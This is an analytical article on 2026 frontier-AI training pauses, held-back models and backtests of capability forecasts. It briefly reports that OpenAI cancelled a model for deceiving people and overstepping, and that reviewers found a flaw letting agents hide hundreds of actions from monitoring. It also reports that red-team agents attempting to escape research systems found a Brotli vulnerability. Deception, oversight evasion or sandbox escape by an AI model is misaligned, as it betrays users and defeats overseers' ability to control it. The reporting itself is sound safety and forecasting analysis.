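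OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra eight days into this pause. During the pause, the company could not use reinforcement learning to correct the model's behavior. Afterward, it would have had at most a month to do so and still meet the October date. The pause may have contributed to the cancellation, although Jain's reasons concerned the model itself.

### Anthropic's delay, reported twice

Anthropic had also slowed some work during the summer. According to Hindustan Times (2026), it suspended certain cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

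That month, Amodei argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and let outside evaluators confirm that they had.

Anthropic first disclosed on October 26, in the filing for its share offering, that it had recently delayed the start of pretraining for its next large model by "more than a month", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Hindustan Times opened its report by saying that Anthropic had "paused training", which suggests a run already in progress, but went on to describe a delay to pretraining.

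Anthropic made the disclosure in the risk factors, the roughly 94-page section of its filing that lists what could go wrong for shareholders. The company also warned in that section that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and that pauses in training could delay revenue. Companies have to include such warnings, and many describe things that never happen. The statement about pretraining is stronger evidence because it reports a decision Anthropic had already made.

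On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in a second part of his essay that the company was delaying pretraining of its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company would use the time to work on security and alignment. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

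The filing and the essay probably describe the same delay. Both concern pretraining of the company's next frontier model, both mention security, and "more than a month" fits "at least six weeks". A run due in November would not have started by October 26, so Anthropic could already have decided to postpone it. Tech Trenches also treats the two as one. If there were two delays, the run would already have been postponed once to reach the November date, and the total delay would be more than ten weeks. Amodei was stressing how much Anthropic was giving up, so he would have had good reason to mention the larger figure. The main evidence for two delays is that the filing reportedly gave theft as the only reason, whereas the essay added alignment, but Anthropic could easily have found a second use for the same six weeks.

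### What six weeks costs

Amodei called the delay "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model suggesting that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The model comes from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group where Lifland works, and he thinks its estimate is slightly too low.

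The two men are measuring different things. A six-week delay could decide which company has the best model on a given day, but Anthropic's research continues while the run is on hold. Its engineers can keep testing changes on small models and post-training its existing large ones. A run that starts in January should therefore benefit from a better recipe than one that started in November, which makes up for much of the delay.

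Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Amodei's commitments. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Lifland estimates that if companies followed such a rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The waits add up because they apply to every new model, while the pretraining delay happens once. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, assuming that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

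These figures come from a model of events that haven't happened, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. He also favors a much longer slowdown, which gives him some reason to find six weeks too short. But his main point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Pausing one stage of a project delays the whole project by less than the length of the pause if people can do useful work on the other stages.

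For the same reason, a pretraining delay takes a long time to show up in the release record. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. All three must have come from pretraining that was already finished. Even on its original schedule, the postponed run would not have produced a model for customers until well into 2027, after months of pretraining, post-training and testing. If the postponement does cause a gap between releases, outsiders will find it hard to distinguish from any other gap.

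### Finished models kept from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but said it was too dangerous for general release. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorized group gained access to it that same day. In October Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The claim about the lead is hard to check because it depends on how Mythos would have compared with rival models that February. The length of the hold is more informative. Anthropic kept Mythos back for four months, or about 17 weeks, and Epoch AI found that the median leader on its index stays on top for about seven weeks. The leading public model would usually have changed twice in that time.

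Most restrictions on releasing models for safety reasons are partial or temporary. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity partners for 13 days before it opened the model to paying customers. In November, Anthropic was still holding some newer models back from general release while it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. Forecasts about the "best available model" therefore need to specify which users they cover, because a few hundred vetted organizations may have access to a model weeks before ordinary subscribers do.

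In passages that Lifland quotes from the November essay, Amodei also proposes letting governments block a model's commercial release, and even its training and use inside a company, if it presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland agrees, though he expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

A draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress before the essay was much narrower. According to Tech Trenches, which cites Politico, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and the department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Nothing Jain reportedly said about GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the model would have met that standard. Under a law like the draft, companies would still make most decisions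 to hold a model back.

### How the release record understates progress

The release record contains only what companies choose to sell or give away, so it lags behind what they have. This lag can mislead forecasters when it changes, though a constant lag does little harm. Suppose that a company's best internal model gains one point a month on some index. At the start of the year the company releases each model one month after finishing it, and by the end of the year it waits four months. Its internal models gain 12 points over the year, but its public ones gain only 9 because the delay has grown by three months. An outsider looking only at releases would underestimate the rate of progress by 25 percent.

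If the company had always waited four months, the outsider would have seen every score late but measured the right rate. If it now goes back to waiting one month, its public scores will jump by three points even without a recent breakthrough.

In the 2026 cases, the gap between internal and public models ranged from several weeks to about four months. Mythos is at the upper end, according to Amodei. OpenAI had a version of GPT-6.1 Astra good enough to test for release by late September, and its next flagship reached the public within seven weeks. Google employees were using Gemini 3.5 Pro in May, although by most accounts that model was little better than the ones on sale. This range comes from three models that attracted publicity, so the usual gap could well be smaller. The gap could also be larger at companies that never discuss their unreleased models.

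An internal model may also not be ready to use. OpenAI points out in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. Some of the time between a model's first good score and its release goes to ordinary work that customers would want done.

Holding a model back for the same length of time conceals more improvement when progress is faster. From August to October 2026, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, a four-month hold conceals as much improvement as an eight-month hold would have a year earlier. METR attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration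 to Anthropic's own use of AI. METR called the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and readers of the published report can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

OpenAI has suggested a measure that doesn't depend on releases at all. According to thezvi, it published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed this as a way to follow progress. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

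perplexity = eᴸ

Here L is the average loss per token, measured in natural logarithms. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among five equally likely tokens. If loss falls from 1.70 to 1.55, perplexity falls from about 5.5 to 4.7.

Regular loss figures of this kind would reveal a successful pretraining run even if the company never released the model, and they would have helped settle the argument over Orion. But they would miss most of what reinforcement learning adds, and GPT-4's example shows that they reveal little about particular skills. Outsiders would also have to trust the company's choice of test text.

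### Whether safety was the real reason

Executives have an obvious motive to blame safety for a delay. Alphabet's shares fell by about 3 percent on the day Bloomberg reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because of weak coding, while Anthropic's rose by 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced a delay for safety. Some funds had to buy Anthropic's stock that day because the index company MSCI was adding it to its global indexes at the close, which makes the comparison less striking. Still, investors evidently didn't see the six-week delay as a serious setback.

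Meta is the clearest example of a safety explanation that conflicts with other evidence. Zuckerberg wrote that the company had delayed Muse for safety and security, but if he meant Muse Spark, the delay was due to its performance, according to earlier leaks. No comparable leak contradicts OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, which suggests it wasn't seeking publicity, and it could have chosen a more flattering excuse than a model that deceives people. If it had only wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a weak model, it could have released it as a smaller update or said nothing. Safety is therefore unlikely to have been purely a cover story, though 6.1 may also have been only a modest improvement, in which case OpenAI would have given up less by cancelling it.

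Tech Trenches makes the fullest case that Anthropic's delay served publicity. It argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime and repeatedly issued warnings about AI close to a product launch or financing event. The September essay, for example, came ten days before Opus 5.5.

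The timing is weak evidence. Anthropic released a model every 29 days on average in the first half of 2026, by Segreto's count. If the releases were evenly spaced, a randomly chosen day would have about a 70 percent chance of falling within ten days of one. A coincidence with the share offering would be more suspicious, because the offering happened only once, but Anthropic had already sold the shares, for $81 billion, when Amodei published the second essay. Before the sale, when enthusiasm would have helped most, the company described the same delay as a risk to its revenue. Tech Trenches takes this change of tone as a sign of opportunism, which may be fair. It also accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

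OpenAI's 11-day pause in September left evidence that outsiders can check. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. Brotli's developers have since released updated versions and a public record of the problem. In a separate review, two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The evidence shows that OpenAI had real security problems to solve, but not that 11 days were enough to solve them or that the company gave up much by pausing.

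Amodei has also claimed that Anthropic often gave up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. The four-month Mythos hold is the best candidate for such a sacrifice. The six-week delay before a training run, which nobody outside the company could have seen, is a much weaker one.

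Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Some of the verification could come from embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit them, though thezvi writes that neither is giving them the full access it promised. METR's researchers were inside Anthropic until October 29, three days after the company disclosed the pretraining delay to investors. They were there to study how fast its models were improving, but they may have been among the few outsiders who could have learned when the run was originally due to start.

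## Forecasts of the best available models, tested against results

Anthropic postponed a training run and Google cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, and each setback disrupted forecasts about that company. The best score across all companies should be easier to predict, because a competitor can still set the next record when one company's project fails. The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI gives each model a single score, can be used to test this, since the same method can forecast one company's best score or the whole field's.

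The index exists because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best models then get almost everything right, and the test can no longer separate them. Epoch AI links old tests to newer ones through models tested on both. Globaia, which charts the results, explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet always scores 130 and GPT-5 always scores 150, and that only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

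### A straight line from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

Suppose a forecaster had asked on August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, what the record would be on September 3, 2026, 392 days later. The simplest method is to draw a line from an earlier record holder to GPT-5 and extend it. GPT-4 Turbo, released on April 9, 2024, has a score of 127.6 in Epoch AI's table of September 2026. GPT-5 came 485 days later and scored 22.4 points more, so the rate was

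22.4 ÷ (485 ÷ 365) ≈ 16.9 points a year

At that rate, another 392 days would add about 18 points, giving a forecast of 168. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Epoch AI scored it at 167. The forecast was one point too high, equivalent to about three weeks of progress, over a period of thirteen months. None of the release dates that Musk gave for Grok 5 were nearly that accurate.

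The forecast depends heavily on the starting model, however.

| Starting model | Released | Score | Points a year up to GPT-5 | Forecast for September 3, 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 126.2 | 9.9 | 160.6 | 6.4 too low |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 9, 2024 | 127.6 | 16.9 | 168.1 | 1.1 too high |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 130.0 | 17.7 | 169.0 | 2.0 too high |
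| o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 136.6 | 14.8 | 165.9 | 1.1 too low |
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 | 11.5 | 162.3 | 4.7 too low |

Epoch AI found that the record began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, which is a good reason to start with data from that month. But nobody had published this reason by August 2025, and Epoch AI's analysis used scores from models released as late as December 2025. A forecaster who used the longest record available would have started with GPT-4 and predicted 161. GPT-5.5 Pro passed that level in April 2026, more than four months early.

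Early results would not have revealed the mistake either. Models set four new records between October 2025 and early February 2026, and the line from GPT-4 was closer to three of them than the line from GPT-4 Turbo was. The faster line, from GPT-4 Turbo, became clearly more accurate only in March.

Testing on September 3 also favors the faster line, because the record score jumped that day. On August 31 the best score in Epoch AI's table was still 162.5, from Claude Fable 5, released in June. The line from GPT-4 Turbo would have been 5.5 points too high that day, and the line from GPT-4 only 1.9 points too low. Which line is more accurate therefore depends on whether the test falls just before or just after a big release. Naming several test dates in advance, or averaging over the whole period, would give a fairer score.

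A one-point error is also about the smallest this index can detect, because scores shift between editions. ProPakistani reported in June that Fable 5 had 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro 160, while the September edition gives them 162.5 and 161.7. GPT-4 had 125.8 in an earlier edition, which still gives a forecast of 161. In that edition Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September it was slightly behind. Scores are also uncertain within a single edition. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4 Turbo runs from 123.0 to 128.8, and the forecast is 172 using the lower value and 167 using the higher.

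### The field compared with single companies

The same table can be used to test whether the field is easier to forecast than one company. For each of four companies, the calculation below draws a line from the score of its leading model of early 2024 (released between February and May) to that of its best model when GPT-5 was released. The line is then extended and compared with the company's actual best score on four dates: December 31, 2025, and March 31, June 30 and August 31, 2026.

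| Whose best score | Points a year assumed | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any company | 16.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 too high |
| OpenAI | 16.9 | 3.4 | 6.2 too high |
| Anthropic | 12.5 | 3.6 | 6.8 too low |
| Google | 17.6 | 7.3 | 10.5 too high |
| Meta | 10.8 | 7.9 | 10.6 too high |

The field was only slightly easier to forecast than OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because OpenAI made both of the models that define the field's line. Google and Meta were much harder. Google's best score barely moved between February and July 2026, when Gemini 3.5 Pro was not released as expected. Meta had no new flagship for a year after Llama 4, so its line was more than 10 points too high in March, but it was 6 points too low after Muse Spark came out.

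A forecaster in August 2025 would also have had to guess which companies would prove predictable. Google's models had been improving by 17.6 points a year and Anthropic's by 12.5, which would have made Google look like the stronger challenger to OpenAI. A year later, Anthropic held the record and Google was more than five points behind. Forecasting the field as a whole avoids that guess, which is probably its main advantage. The test covers only one starting date and five trend lines, so the exact averages shouldn't be given much weight.

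### Choosing between curves

Drawing a line through two models ignores most of the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to early data only, used it to predict later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. This is much closer to real forecasting than choosing the curve that best fits the full data.

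The researchers ran the comparison on four measures. On three of them (the index, METR's time horizon and a score combined from several mathematics tests), a pair of straight lines performed best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The separate lines allow reasoning models to start higher as well as improve faster, and these models improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine a precise rate. This uncertainty matters much more for a five-year forecast than for a six-month one, because a straight line and a hyperbola diverge widely over five years.

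On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best and progress had not sped up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and companies have not focused reinforcement learning on similar tasks. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Forecasts based on them may therefore be too optimistic about work that is harder to grade. However, the evidence from WeirdML is thin because it includes only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

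Using two lines also involves some hindsight, because nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before the first ones appeared in September 2024. In the September 2026 version, that line begins almost 5 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the older rate of 6 points a year. A forecaster in mid-2024 who extended the existing trend perfectly would have missed both the jump and the faster climb after it. Extrapolation works between changes of method, but a curve fitted to past scores does not show when the next change will come.

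Epoch AI's September version offers a cleaner test, because the researchers took their data on September 1, before Astra came out. They fitted the reasoning line to 13 record holders, the last of them Claude Fable 5. The line gives 165.3 for September 3, with a 90 percent interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's 167 falls well within that interval, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the range covers more than seven months of progress.

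The next test was Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 10. Globaia gives it a score of 174. The trend line gives 168 for that date, and the top of the interval is almost exactly 174. At 14 points a year, the record should not have reached 174 until about April 2027. About one forecast in twenty should be followed by a score at or above the top of its interval, so one such score does not refute the trend. A second would be good evidence that the rate had changed again.

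The forum post *General capability* raises a more basic objection to all of these lines. It compares the index to IQ and argues that the index's units come from modelling assumptions. Nobody can show that going from 130 to 140 is the same improvement as going from 150 to 160, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. The forecasts can still be tested, because a forecast of 168 can be compared with a score of 167. But steady progress on the index need not mean steady progress in practice, since a model's usefulness to a programmer could jump or stay flat while the index rises in a straight line.

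### METR's time horizon

A time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in hours of work. METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's data, has skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model itself works.

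METR's horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters describe them by a doubling time. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d days, then after t days it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

METR published three doubling times in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, each for a different part of its data. It also listed a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released on November 24, 2025. A forecaster could have used these figures to predict the horizon on April 7, 2026, 134 days after the model's release.

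| Data used | Doubling time | Forecast for April 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 8.6 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 10.8 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 15.1 hours |

Globaia gives the April reading as roughly 17 hours. All three forecasts were too low, and the one based on the longest history was the furthest off, at about half the measured value. In March METR had corrected an assumption in its method, which lowered recent readings by up to 20 percent. Applying that correction to the starting value would lower all three forecasts further. As with the index, older data made the forecast growth slower because it came from before the change to reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that METR's series accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024, compared with 90 percent in its own index six months earlier.

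Differences in doubling time matter more over longer periods. In two years, a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 13-fold, while one that doubles every 89 days grows almost 300-fold. The starting model and the April reading were only four months apart, so even the slowest forecast was off by no more than a factor of two.

METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the 17-hour figure is a rough estimate. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of them and on the shape of the fitted curve. If a set had only four tasks longer than 16 hours, for instance, solving three instead of two would raise the success rate on them from 50 to 75 percent.

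Forecasters can extend this trend but cannot check it. Globaia gives the current doubling time as 129 days. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 17 hours in April to about 72 hours by the end of 2026, or nearly two working weeks. Without longer tasks, METR could not distinguish a model with that horizon from one that had stopped at 30 hours. Writing such tasks is slow and expensive because METR also needs people to complete them, and the tasks have to get longer as fast as the horizon does.

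### What people expected

People can consider things that a curve leaves out, such as a company's plans or a new training method. Their expectations can be compared with METR's recent finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. The finding is based on a calculation using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Globaia, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterward. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's ratio of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

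Several close observers had expected much less. METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration, thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. His highest figure equals the lowest in METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, had also underestimated the pace. On November 10, the group put METR's finding into its model. It took the pace to have doubled and attributed 80 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to AI, a speedup of about 1.7 times (2^0.8). Three months earlier, according to Globaia, even the group's most bullish author had given a pace this fast less than a 4 percent chance.

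The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. A research pace of 1.7 times from AI alone puts the real world roughly five months ahead of that scenario. The scenario was closer on this point than the group's forecasts from a year later, even though the group had more evidence by then. This comparison covers only research speed, so it does not show whether the scenario's other predictions were early or late.

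Expert panels have also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from specialists and from people with strong forecasting records, ran a panel in 2026 whose median forecasts for the end of that year had nearly come true by May. Forecasts of product releases, however, were usually too early. In 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected GPT-5 about a year too soon. Both errors can occur at once, because a company can miss every release date for a named model while the industry's benchmark scores rise faster than expected.

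The result used to judge these forecasters is uncertain. When METR adds other companies' models to the calculation, the acceleration falls to 1.4 times, which would make Greenblatt nearly right. Globaia relays two interpretations of the lower figure. If Anthropic lagged behind its rivals in 2025, some of its later gains were catching up, and 1.4 is more accurate. If rivals' earlier models were better tuned to these tests, 1.4 is too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR raised itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

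Outsiders also had less evidence at the time than one might now assume from the numbers. Anthropic's own estimate, in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. METR's was higher mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express says three of these finished training between July and October. thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could have argued that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

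The newsletter Scheme, as summarized by Globaia, points out that a one-time jump fits the data as well as a process in which each better model speeds up work on the next. If the present pace holds, 2027 will bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate, but if each model keeps speeding up work on the next, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives four to five. All six of the project's forecasters now expect that during 2027 an AI will match the research judgment of the best people at an AI company and do all of the company's programming. According to Scheme, if one larger training run caused most of the jump, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 instead of 2027. Test scores from the first half of 2027 should help decide between the two explanations, provided the tests can still measure the models.

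### An audit of the evidence

Both backtests extend a trend over time without explaining it. To explain it, a researcher would want to know how much computation went into each model and how capable the model turned out to be. Costa (2026) set out to build a forecast from those two measures but concluded that the public record couldn't support one. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* is instead an audit of that record, with evidence up to August 12, 2026.

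Only seven of the 62 AI systems in the audit have both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon, because the two kinds of information come from different companies. All 35 open-weight models have computation estimates, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 26 have horizons, but 19 have no computation estimate, including every closed model from 2026. A trend line through the seven systems would be weak evidence of why capabilities rose, since data, training methods and the effort spent on each answer changed over the same years.

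Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative observations he counted, or 73 percent, come from METR's time-horizon program. He measures this concentration by summing the squares of each source's share, which gives 0.542. The reciprocal is 1.85, so the record is about as varied as one drawn from fewer than two equally large sources. If METR's tasks happen to favor a certain kind of model, all 52 observations will share that bias, and averaging them won't remove it. Costa does not blame METR for this, but he wants other organizations to run comparable measurements over several years so that someone can estimate any such bias.

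Costa's third finding is that changing a test may change the measured rate of progress even when the models stay the same. METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon with version 1.1, and seven systems have results on both. Costa compared the two on a logarithmic scale and found a slope of 1.206, meaning that each doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of 120 days on version 1.0 would become about 100 days on version 1.1. Seven systems are too few to be sure of this, and the 95 percent interval for the slope runs from 1.02, which is almost no difference, to 1.39. He estimates that detecting a 10 percent distortion would take between 23 and 31 systems tested on both versions.

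The answer can also depend on how the scores are transformed. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, with their scores on its harder replacement, MMLU-Pro. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.3 with raw percentages, almost 2 with logarithms, and close to 1 with the logit, a transformation that stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. The same models could therefore appear to improve at about the same rate on both tests or almost twice as fast on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer choices, so any formula is unlikely to convert scores exactly from one test to the other.

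The audit is a preprint by a single author, who chose the 62 systems partly because they had the records he needed for his original forecast. Its percentages would be different in another sample. The 73 percent figure also depends on the counting method. METR's 52 observations match two readings, at 50 and 80 percent success, for each of 26 systems. Counting each system once would leave METR with 26 of 45 observations, or 58 percent, which is still a heavy reliance on one source.

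Costa's criticism applies less to a forecast such as the one for September 3, 2026. He accepts that a model based only on release dates can be useful when computation figures are missing, and the Epoch index draws on dozens of benchmarks instead of one program. He asks forecasters to state exactly which version of a test they mean, freeze the forecast and score it later. The missing data matter more for predicting what would happen if the conditions behind the trend changed, for instance if companies could no longer buy enough chips or stopped adding computation to their training runs. That can't be predicted by extrapolating from past release dates, and the public record has seven systems to estimate it from.

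## How far a report of a failed project should change a forecast

A trend line for the whole field doesn't reflect news, so a forecaster who reads that a company's flagship model has failed must decide whether to lower the line. Such reports have been a good guide to what would happen to that model but a poor one to how fast the best available model would improve.

### Eight reported setbacks compared

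The table leaves out Grok 5, which is late, because nobody has reported it as a failure. The last column counts the months from the first report to the company's next flagship release, even if that release was the model in the report.

| Project | First report | Source | Stated cause | Later confirmed? | What the company released | Months to next flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion (OpenAI) | November 9, 2024 | Unnamed employees | Method: too little good data | Partly, by named engineers | GPT-4.5 | 4 |
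| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic) | November 2024 | One unnamed person | Cost: too small a gain for its size | No | No 3.5 Opus, but later Claude Opus 4 | 6 |
| Behemoth (Meta) | May 15, 2025 | Unnamed people | Method and management | No, though Meta described difficult post-training | No Behemoth, but later Muse Spark | 11 |
| R2 (DeepSeek) | August 2025 | Unnamed people | Hardware: failed training on Huawei chips | No | No R2, but later V4 | 8 |
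| Avocado (Meta) | March 12, 2026 | Unnamed people | Performance below Gemini 3.0 | No | Muse Spark | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro (Google) | July 16, 2026 | Ten current and former employees | Weak coding, management | Cancellation yes, causes no | Gemini 4 Argon | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September 28, 2026 | Newspaper, then the company | Safety: deception and overstepping | Yes, the same day | GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 |
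| Anthropic's next pretraining run | October 26, 2026 | Share-offering filing | Security | The company's own statement | Fable 5.2, from an earlier run | Under 1 |

The first six reports described models that were weak or that the company could not train as planned. In all six cases the company dropped the model, released it late or gave it a lesser name. This record probably overstates how reliable such reports are, since people forget leaks that come to nothing, but a report like these should still substantially change a forecast for the model it names.

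The last column is a weaker measure of severity than it seems. The four cases from 2024 and 2025 took four to eleven months and the four from 2026 took three or less, but by 2026 companies were releasing models far more often, with or without setbacks. The number of months also depends on which models count as flagships. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after the report about 3.5 Opus, and it scores 141.8 in Epoch AI's table, 1.2 points below Opus 4.

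Employees complained that Orion, 3.5 Opus and the discarded versions of Gemini 3.5 Pro were better than what their companies already had, but not by enough. Meta's staff similarly asked whether Behemoth's improvements were large enough to justify a public release, according to RTÉ's *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model*. These employees were comparing a new model with a cheaper one, which may have been improving unusually fast. Google's Flash models doubled their score on one coding test between May and September 2026. Some flagships may therefore disappoint because the field is moving quickly.

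Some causes of setbacks are more likely than others to affect other companies. DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips did not affect American companies, which trained on other hardware. Quarrels between divisions at Google could not slow down Anthropic, and may have helped it recruit. A shortage of good text or affordable chips could affect everyone, so the reports about Orion and 3.5 Opus are the most relevant to the whole field. The two safety cases don't suggest that models had stopped improving, though similar rules could slow every company if all adopted them.

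A company whose model had disappointed usually came back behind the leader. On the day each model came out, GPT-4.5 was 5 points below the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Opus 4 was 4 points below, Muse Spark 6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro more than 12. Most new models don't set a record, so this is only mild evidence of lasting harm. Meta had in fact closed part of its gap, since Llama 4 Maverick had been 14 points below the record when the Behemoth report appeared. After the two safety cases, by contrast, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places on the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

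### Whether the field slowed after the reports

Many readers took the Orion report as a sign that the whole industry was slowing down. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) summarized the report the day it appeared and added that "the rate of improvement seems to be slowing down". The Decoder wrote that the slowdown affected the entire AI industry, though the report was about one model at one company. Sparks's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (November 26, 2024) said evidence was mounting that an era of exponential growth might be ending. Three weeks later, according to the dates in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's o1 raised the record by 6 points.

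One test of such conclusions is how much the record rose in the six months after each report. At Epoch AI's long-run rate, it would have risen by about 7 points.

| Report | Record at the time | Record six months later | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion, November 9, 2024 | 136.6 (o1-mini) | 147.1 (o3) | 10.4 |
| Behemoth, May 15, 2025 | 147.1 (o3) | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 3.2 |
| R2, August 2025 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 6.2 |
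| Avocado, March 12, 2026 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 166 to 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | About 8 |

The four rises average about 7 points, so on the whole the field kept improving at its usual rate. Six months have not yet passed since the Gemini report of July 2026, when the record was 162.5. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in less than four months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The trend implied a rise of 4 or 5 points over that time, and the actual rise was 11 or 12, though part of the difference may come from revisions to the index.

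The Behemoth window looks like an exception, but that depends on its end date. The record rose by 3.2 points, less than half the usual amount and about what one would expect if progress had slowed to half its speed. The window closed on November 15, 2025, three days before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1. Including those three days increases the rise to 6.0 points.

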